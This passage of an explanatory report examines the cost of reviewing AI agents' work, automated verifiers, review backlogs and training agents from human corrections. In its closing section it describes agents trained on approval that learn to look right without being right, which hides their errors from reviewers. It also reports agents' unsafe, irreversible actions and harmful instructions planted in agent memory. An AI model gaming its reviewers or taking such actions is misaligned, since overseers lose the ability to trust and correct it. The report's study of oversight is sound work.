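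But about 3% of the losing results, or up to 2% of all tasks, were catastrophic, meaning dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The analysis leaves out the cost of these mistakes and assumes that the reviewer rejects every inadequate result. Trying GPT-5 once saves about 44 minutes per task, but that saving would disappear if reviewers missed half of the catastrophic results and each missed one did harm equivalent to about 80 hours of work.

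These are 2025 models, and newer ones would do better. A model as fast as GPT-5 that won 70% of comparisons would make the expert 1.7 times as fast with one try, if review time stayed the same. A model that always won would make her only 3.6 times as fast, because she would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result. Once agents are good, further savings have to come from quicker or fewer reviews.

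An expert working without AI is also becoming a less realistic alternative to a supervised agent. *Joules-to-GDP* (Hartley, Hennessy and colleagues, 2026) reused the 220 tasks to compare the value of AI work with its cost and energy use. It found that AI has more trouble matching experts who use AI than matching experts who work alone. A company whose experts already use AI should compare the supervised agent with those experts.

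### A hybrid service against freelancers

*Tendem* (Toloka Team, 2025) compares three of the four options on actual tasks. Tendem is a commercial service in which an AI agent does routine work while human experts check risky steps, refine drafts and take over when the agent gets stuck. Its maker, Toloka, commissioned 94 tasks such as collecting business contacts, cleaning up data and writing market reports. The company gave each one to Tendem, to a freelancer hired through Upwork and to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. One reviewer per task rated the three results without knowing where they came from.

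| | Tendem | Upwork freelancer | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rated good | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Rated bad | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Median time to delivery | 16.4 hours | 35.0 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Median price | $32 | $50 | Subscription |
| Average price | $69 | $48 | Subscription |

Tendem's results were clearly better than the freelancers', and it delivered them in about half the time. Toloka emphasises that Tendem's median price was 36% lower, but its mean price was 44% higher because a few tasks needed a lot of expert work. A company that buys many tasks effectively pays the mean price per task. Dividing that price by the share of good results gives about $93 per good result from Tendem and $90 from freelancers, so the two cost practically the same.

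The prices aren't quite comparable, either. Toloka calculated each one as the cost of human labour plus the agent's computing costs. For Tendem, that seems to leave out overheads and profit, whereas the freelancers' prices were what a client paid.

Tendem's makers ran this test themselves, and some of their choices may have favoured it. They preferred the cheapest freelancers with a job success score above 80%, along with promising newcomers, so better-paid freelancers might have produced better work. They also recruited the reviewers from their own professional network. The 34-point gap between Tendem and ChatGPT Agent doesn't show how much the human experts added, because Tendem uses a different agent. Some of the gain came from takeovers, so the result provides little evidence about short corrections.

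### When there is more work than reviewers can read

Reviewers also have limited time, and results queue when agents produce more than people can read. In the simplest queueing model, where work arrives at random and review times vary widely, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a review, where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average 15 minutes, results wait an average of one hour when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and almost five hours when she is busy 95% of the time. To avoid these delays, a company has to hire more reviewers, shorten the reviews or let some work through unread.

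*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI.

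Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise may have had causes other than AI. In their main analysis, He and colleagues compared developers with themselves before they used AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated a 46% increase. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, gave average increases of 14% and 18%. Neither was statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers argue that such methods understate a gain that grows with use.

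Review did not keep up with the increase:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with human approval but no comment | 50% | 50% |
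| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. If comments are a fair sign of careful reading, each person's capacity for careful reading hardly changed, and the extra work got either a quick approval or no human review. By a rough calculation from the table, about nine times as many pull requests went through without human review as before.

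The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and bug fixes followed AI-written changes no more often than new features did. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary, because neither measure captures undiscovered faults, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. The company also replaced human reviews with AI reviews over the same months, so the study can't separate the effect of removing human reviews from the effect of adding AI ones.

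The AI tools also became a noticeable expense. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company did not limit AI use, so other companies may spend less and gain less.

Open-source projects show a similar review gap among the heaviest users of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. For AI-written pull requests in general, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower than for the others, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

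AI reviews alone don't seem to solve the problem of having too much code to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that they do, although its correlations can't show cause and effect, and teams may adopt AI review because they already have too much to read. Of the developers surveyed, 89% checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which also takes time. Only 13% used AI to decide which pull requests to review first.

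### Automated verifiers as a first filter

An automated verifier can save reviewers time only if it catches enough errors without raising too many false alarms. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) illustrates this with an older experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks and then judged whether the plans were valid. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones.

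The 100 checks therefore stopped seven invalid plans and one valid plan. They are worthwhile only if an invalid plan does at least 14 times as much damage as a check costs. After the checks, 41% of the accepted plans were still invalid, down from 45%. These figures come from GPT-4 checking its own work, so they don't show how well a person would have done.

In the same experiment, a program that applied the puzzle's exact rules was far more useful. It sent invalid plans back to GPT-4 with feedback, and the number of valid plans rose from 40 to 88 out of 100. Exact checks like this, such as confirming that an invoice adds up, should come before any human review. But most office tasks also have requirements that no fixed set of rules covers.

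More recent models are still unreliable judges of long tasks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six of them to find mistakes in agents' runs. One test used 600 programming runs, 306 of which contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the flawed runs but also about 55% of the sound ones, according to the published scores. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 17% of the sound runs, but only 32% of the flawed ones.

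With GPT-5.5's error rates, the verifier in the four-way comparison would reduce the expert's time from 53 to 41 minutes and leave 7% of results wrong. With Opus 4.6's error rates, it would reduce her time to 16 minutes but leave 27% wrong. Newer models have since replaced both and may judge more accurately.

The judges have higher F1 scores on computer-use tasks, up to 88%. F1 combines the share of flawed runs that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A judge that flagged every run would still score 86%, because 541 of the 721 computer-use runs contained a mistake, so a company should look at false alarms and missed errors separately.

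Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small verifier, on runs in which annotators had marked the mistakes. Agents attempted each task several times, and Scout picked the attempt most likely to be right. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on the Terminal-Bench computer-use tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on the SWE-bench programming tasks. On scientific tasks, which Scout was not trained on, the rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

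The largest of these gains is only seven or eight of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench, the 75.6% is Claude Opus 4.6's score. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% with a single attempt, so Scout beat the best agent by 1.2 points. The paper is also still a draft, with placeholders for some results.

The best of several attempts may still not be good enough. About one in ten Terminal-Bench tasks and one in five SWE-bench tasks still failed, and if every attempt at a task is wrong, Scout can only choose a wrong one. An audit of the runs found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and annotators had marked 54% of the 65 as correct steps. Scout may also miss serious damage, because it learned from labels like these.

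*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to do the work and to check it. The agent attempts each task ten times. One instance of the model checks claims on which the attempts disagree against the original files, while another tries to disprove claims on which they agree. A fresh instance then reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and revises it. On five benchmarks of office and programming work, this raised the average score from 47.2 to 53.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 56.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

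Agreement between attempts was weak evidence that an answer was right. On one benchmark of banking, legal and consulting tasks, 34% of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, the most common value was wrong 53% of the time, but at least one attempt had the right value 74% of the time. VeriHarness therefore gained most from disagreements. When it missed a shared error, it had usually checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step.

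Human knowledge contributed to these gains. The researchers gave the verifier 18 written procedures for checking and revising particular kinds of work, such as spreadsheets and code changes. Without them, Opus 4.8 gained about four points instead of more than six. VeriHarness records the evidence for each change and lists the questions it couldn't settle, which could show a reviewer where to look, but it doesn't produce an overall score that a company could use as a routing signal.

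This kind of verification is expensive. Choosing the best attempt cost $3.92 per task with Opus 4.8, and revising it brought the cost to roughly $12, excluding the attempts themselves. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or around $4 each, so nine extra attempts add about $35 per task.

In GDPval, a human review cost $86 and having an expert do the task cost $361. If automated verification saved the expert from redoing six tasks in every 100, it would save about $22 per task, less than half of the $47 it costs. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but on work of this length, the labour saved by a six-point gain doesn't cover the cost of verification. To be worth its cost, verification also has to prevent errors that would otherwise reach a client or do damage. With average scores of 53 and 56, many results would still need a person to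 check them.

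## Using corrections to train the agent

A correction saves far more time if it stops the agent from repeating the mistake. In the earlier cost example, an expert spent 35 minutes on a correction and its second review. Suppose the same error occurs in 1% of the company's next 1,000 tasks. The expert would have to deal with it about ten more times. If training on her first correction prevents half of those repeats, it saves her about 175 minutes, in addition to whatever it saved on the original task.

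Most of the theory about learning from corrections, and many of the experiments, come from robotics. There, a person usually starts by demonstrating a task, and a program learns to imitate her.

### Why demonstrations are not enough

In plain imitation learning, an expert does the task many times, and the learner trains to predict the action she took in each situation. This works as long as the learner stays in situations like hers, but its first mistake can put it in one she never demonstrated. For example, a bookkeeper who always registers companies correctly never shows how to fix a company's record that is wrongly marked "private individual".

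Suppose the learner has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step while it is on the expert's path, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It then gets an average of 0.5 steps wrong in a 10-step task and 2.0 in a 20-step task. The average is almost four times as high in the longer task because the learner is about twice as likely to leave the path, and leaving it leads to about twice as many wrong steps.

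Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result. If the learner disagrees with the expert at a share ε of the situations the expert meets, and each step costs at most 1, then over T steps

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

On some tasks, the extra loss does grow with the square of the task's length, so no better guarantee is possible for plain imitation without further assumptions.

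### DAgger

The solution that Ross and colleagues propose is to collect the expert's advice in the situations the learner gets itself into. They call the method DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner attempts the task, and the system records every situation it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.
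3. The expert says what she would do in each of these situations.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the developers keep the version that performs best on separate test runs.

The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, because an untrained learner may get into situations that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that it often worked best for the expert to do this only in the first round.

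DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of T with a number u:

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε_N + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the task if the expert does everything afterwards. The formula comes from comparing runs that differ only in who chose one action. For example, the expert might take over after step 5 in one run and after step 6 in another, so that only the sixth action has a different chooser. The learner's choice differs from the expert's with some probability, and a different choice adds at most u. Adding these differences over all T steps gives u times T times the average error rate. The rate ε_N is the average error of the best single policy (rule for choosing actions) on all the situations collected in N rounds. It may be higher than ε because these situations are more varied than those in the expert's own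 runs.

The guarantee therefore depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. An agent can learn from corrections how to fix a wrong customer record, but no later action will recover a payment sent to a fraudster, so the agent has to learn to avoid errors of that kind.

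Other conditions are harder to meet. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning the training error has a single lowest point that the learner can find. Neural networks generally don't have this property. The proof also assumes unlimited runs in each round and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, while the robot experiments below used two to four. DAgger's bound explains why it helps to collect data from the learner's own runs, but it doesn't predict how well a particular agent will do.

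### Letting the expert step in only when needed

Labelling every situation takes a lot of an expert's time, so in later variants the expert acts only during part of a run. With HG-DAgger, the person watches and decides when to take over, while other methods automate that decision. LazyDAgger requests help when the learner's action is likely to differ too much from the expert's, and RND-DAgger does so when the situation looks unfamiliar. ThriftyDAgger bases its requests on both novelty and risk and keeps human help within a set limit. Fleet-DAgger extends the idea to many robots that share human supervisors.

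*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) tests an automatic method for deciding when a human operator should control a two-armed robot. Before the robot carries out its next short sequence of movements, the program looks for similar camera images in earlier successful runs and compares the movements recorded there with the planned ones. If the match is poor twice in a row, the operator takes over. The program keeps checking what the robot would do next and returns control to it once its planned movements match successful runs again. The robot then trains on the operator's movements.

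The researchers used seven tasks, such as folding a towel or packing objects into a box with a lid. For each task, the robot started with 30 demonstrations. They then compared two rounds of automatic takeovers with two rounds in which the operator decided when to take over, and with ten more full demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 25 unassisted attempts per task:

| Training data | Average success | Extra operator control per task | Gain per minute of control |
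|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | – | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 465 s | 3 points |
| Takeovers started by the operator | 68.6% | 180 s | 13 points |
| Takeovers started by the program | 80.0% | 123 s | 24 points |

Automatic takeovers raised success by 49.1 percentage points and needed about 74% less additional control time than the full demonstrations. This supports the main idea behind DAgger, that a robot learns more from a minute of help where it fails than from a minute of demonstrations of things it can already do. Tang and Zhi think the automatic method did better than the operator partly because people kept control for longer than necessary, which added data about situations the robot could already handle.

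But the last column isn't the gain per minute of working time, because it leaves out the time an operator spends waiting to be called. Full demonstrations don't involve this waiting. If an operator had to stand beside one robot throughout, the advantage of takeovers would be much smaller.

Deciding when to ask for help is also difficult. In a separate test, the researchers moved a box by five centimetres so that the robot's grasp would fail. AutoIntervene called the operator every time and interrupted none of the ten normal runs. Their adapted version of LazyDAgger caught 40% of the failures and interrupted eight of the normal runs, while RND-DAgger caught 80% and interrupted nine. The test covered only one step of one task, so it doesn't show how the methods compare in general.

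*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the waiting time by having one operator supervise several robots. A vision-language model detects when a robot is in trouble. The robot first tries a recovery skill, such as pushing down a ring that is stuck on a peg. If it has no suitable skill, or the skill doesn't work, the operator demonstrates what to do. In a 14-minute session with four robots, people controlled a robot for about six minutes in total, or 11% of the robots' combined time.

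Training on data from these runs raised average success on four tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%, with 20 trials per task before and after. Allowing the robots to use their recovery skills raised the average to 87.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

These are large improvements, but human help explains only part of them. The training data also included the robots' own successful runs, and the researchers didn't compare the result with training on an equal number of ordinary demonstrations. AutoIntervene included such a comparison, so it is better evidence for the value of targeted help. The fall in takeovers is also uncertain because there were so few episodes. Even if people still had to take over in a third of episodes, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no takeovers in seven episodes.

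### People's corrections are often poor

DAgger's bound compares the learner with the expert, so it guarantees little if the expert's actions are bad. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how good people's interventions are. Eight people experienced in controlling robots supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. The researchers also trained a strong policy for each task and used it to estimate how close each action brought the robot to the goal.

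By this measure, the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before. After a typical human intervention, finishing the task would take 3.2 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary human demonstrations.

Some of this may be due to the setup. Participants steered the arm with a special mouse and couldn't rotate its gripper, and takeovers began in awkward positions that a normal demonstration avoids. Participants also sometimes had a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. Such an action may be sensible but still score badly against a policy that learned another way.

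People also tended to intervene after the robot had stopped making progress. An operator who takes over at that point shows the robot how to recover but not which earlier action to avoid, whereas DAgger's expert labels every situation, including the one in which the learner made its mistake. Corrections to many software agents would have the same limitation, since these agents' failures also tend to become visible several steps after the first fault, as in the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied.

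Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use interventions as hints. Their robot learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a reward when it completes the task. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus for the actions a person took. The robot explores these actions more, but if they don't lead to success, the task reward can eventually outweigh the bonus. As people intervene less, the bonus has less influence.

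In the clearest comparison, two robots learned to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. Both imitated human corrections and learned from the task reward, but only one received the bonus. That robot completed 50% of its 30 test attempts, while the other completed none. On a pouring task with ten attempts each, the success rates were 70% with the bonus and 30% without it. The robots with the bonus also needed less human control during training. In a separate test with four people and two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did better than HG-DAgger, which directly imitates every intervention.

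Giving the robot a bonus whenever a person steps in can teach it to value the mistakes that caused the person to step in, because reinforcement learning normally gives an action credit for the rewards that come later. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of how good each action is. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other counts only the task reward, and the system uses it to judge everything that follows an action. Without this separation, larger bonuses made performance worse. In a simple navigation example, the robot got stuck and never reached its goal.

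### Training software agents

The same drift affects language-model agents, and DAgger can reduce it. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to fix software bugs, using a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, as the expert. At each turn, either the small model or the expert acted, and the small model acted more often as training went on. The expert supplied the action to learn from at every turn, even when the small model acted.

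On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the two trained models solved 27.3% and 29.8%. The best other training method, which also used the larger model's advice on the small models' own runs, scored 3.9 and 3.6 points lower. These are modest gains for weak agents. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.6% in Rahman and colleagues' tests. In another version of the training, the small model started each task and the larger one finished it, which is closer to a human takeover. This version beat plain imitation but not the version in which the two models took turns throughout.

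People couldn't provide this much advice. The training set contained 2,338 tasks. If each task took 30 turns and a person needed one minute per turn to give the right action, one pass through the set would take almost 1,200 hours.

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer corrections. The teacher, again a model, corrects the first error in the learner's run, and the learner continues from there. If the learner then succeeds, the corrected part of the run becomes a starting point for further training. The paper argues that DAgger is unsuitable for language-model agents because it treats every label as correct, and teachers make mistakes. Its own method filters out corrections that don't lead to a good result. A person could replace the teacher model and make one short correction per failed task. That correction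 would also point to the cause of the failure instead of the moment someone noticed it.

Human data already help to train parts of these systems other than the agent. Rahman and colleagues trained a verifier on mistakes that annotators had marked, and Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when users would intervene. But training the agent itself requires access to its model. Companies without that access can instead store corrections as written lessons that the agent reads before each task.

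### Checking what an agent has learned

An agent can also write such lessons itself and have experts check them. In *VerificAgent*, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested this at Microsoft with agents that use the online versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The agents started with advice from experts and practised on 50 tasks. After each task, a language model compared the agent's run with its plan and updated a list of lessons. Experts then corrected or deleted false lessons, and the list stayed fixed during the test.

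Some false lessons sounded plausible. One was to press Alt to move through the menus, which works in the desktop program but not in the browser. Another was to click the "Font Color" button to change the colour of text, but the agent had to click the small arrow beside the button to see all the colours. After an expert corrected this lesson, the agent completed a task that required orange text.

OpenAI's computer-use-preview, an early model for operating software, completed 25% of the 36 PowerPoint tasks without any lessons. Expert advice and unchecked lessons together raised this to 47.2%, and checking the lessons raised it to just over 50%. The published figures work out to 9, 17 and 19 tasks, so checking the lessons added only two.

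The results look somewhat better when Word and Excel are included. The published breakdown of failures implies that checking the lessons reduced failures from 41 to 36 of 64 tasks for the OpenAI model, and from 56 to 50 for a smaller model from ByteDance. Before the check, 16 of the OpenAI model's failures came from missing or wrong knowledge. Afterwards none did, but failures from carrying out a correct plan badly rose from 14 to 22. On some tasks, correct lessons apparently helped the agent form a correct plan, which it then failed to carry out properly.

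In a separate internal test, experienced reviewers checked a list of 50 lessons in about 7 minutes using a tool that highlighted phrases likely to be false and let them accept or edit a lesson with one click. The same task took 60 minutes with a spreadsheet. Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether reviewers caught as many false lessons with the tool, and the highlights could draw attention away from false lessons it didn't mark.

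If the lists in the main experiment took a similar time to check, a few minutes of expert time raised success by about eight percentage points, or about 80 more successes over 1,000 similar tasks. This estimate leaves out the time experts spent writing the initial advice, and the difference of five or six tasks in 64 could be partly due to chance. Converting the gain into an hourly rate also makes no sense, because experts would find few new errors in a second hour on the same list.

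Checking stored lessons may matter more for safety than for success rates. The researchers gave the agent 60 harmful instructions, such as never to ask permission before deleting old file versions. Automatic filters kept 47 out of its memory, and reviewers removed the other 13. These instructions were fairly obvious, so reviewers might still miss subtle ones. A bad lesson can affect every later task, so it deserves more of a reviewer's attention than a single bad result.

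### Lessons that don't carry over

A correction that is right for one task can be useless or harmful in the next. In the bookkeeping task, the correction "Arcturus Digital is the client" helps only with that client. "Always register clients as companies" covers more cases, but it will cause an error when the client is a private individual. A better lesson would be to check which type of client the form will create. The person making the correction is usually thinking only about the current task, so someone has to decide which other tasks the correction applies to and test it on them.

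Training can also make an agent worse at things it used to do well, particularly if the new data contain only failures and repairs. To guard against this, the AutoIntervene experiment took two thirds of the examples in each training round from earlier data. Written lessons are easier to undo, since a company can delete one that causes trouble. To undo training, it would have to return to an earlier version of the model or train again.

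Nguyen and colleagues warn that the lessons an agent learns from corrections may reflect individual reviewers' tastes, and suggest having several reviewers vote. A reviewer's preference is a good lesson if the agent works for that reviewer, but not if the company applies it to everyone.

### Training the agent to satisfy the reviewer

Corrections can only teach an agent about errors that someone notices. Suppose an agent gets 40 of 100 tasks wrong, and reviewers notice 20 of these errors. If training removes 90% of the errors of the kind they notice and none of the others, the agent gets 22 of the next 100 tasks wrong, and reviewers notice only two of these errors. Corrections have fallen by 90%, but errors have fallen by only 45%. The reviewers' detection rate has dropped from 50% to 9%, although they are working as carefully as before.

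A company that relied on the falling number of corrections might stop reviewing the agent's work, even though more than a fifth of the results were still wrong. This can happen without any deception by the agent if training removes the visible errors first.

Rewarding the agent for human approval can make it less reliable, because a result that looks right earns the same reward as one that is right. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. An agent trained on their verdicts could learn to describe its process more convincingly without getting more answers right. Where possible, the reward should depend on the outcome, such as whether the accounts balance or the program passes its tests, and human corrections should show the agent how to achieve it.

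To find out whether training has reduced errors or only hidden them, a company needs a set of tasks that it never uses for training. People who didn't supply the corrections should grade the agent's work on these tasks, and they should have more time and better evidence than reviewers have in daily work. The company also has to repeat its planted-error test after each round of training, because the new version of the agent makes different mistakes.
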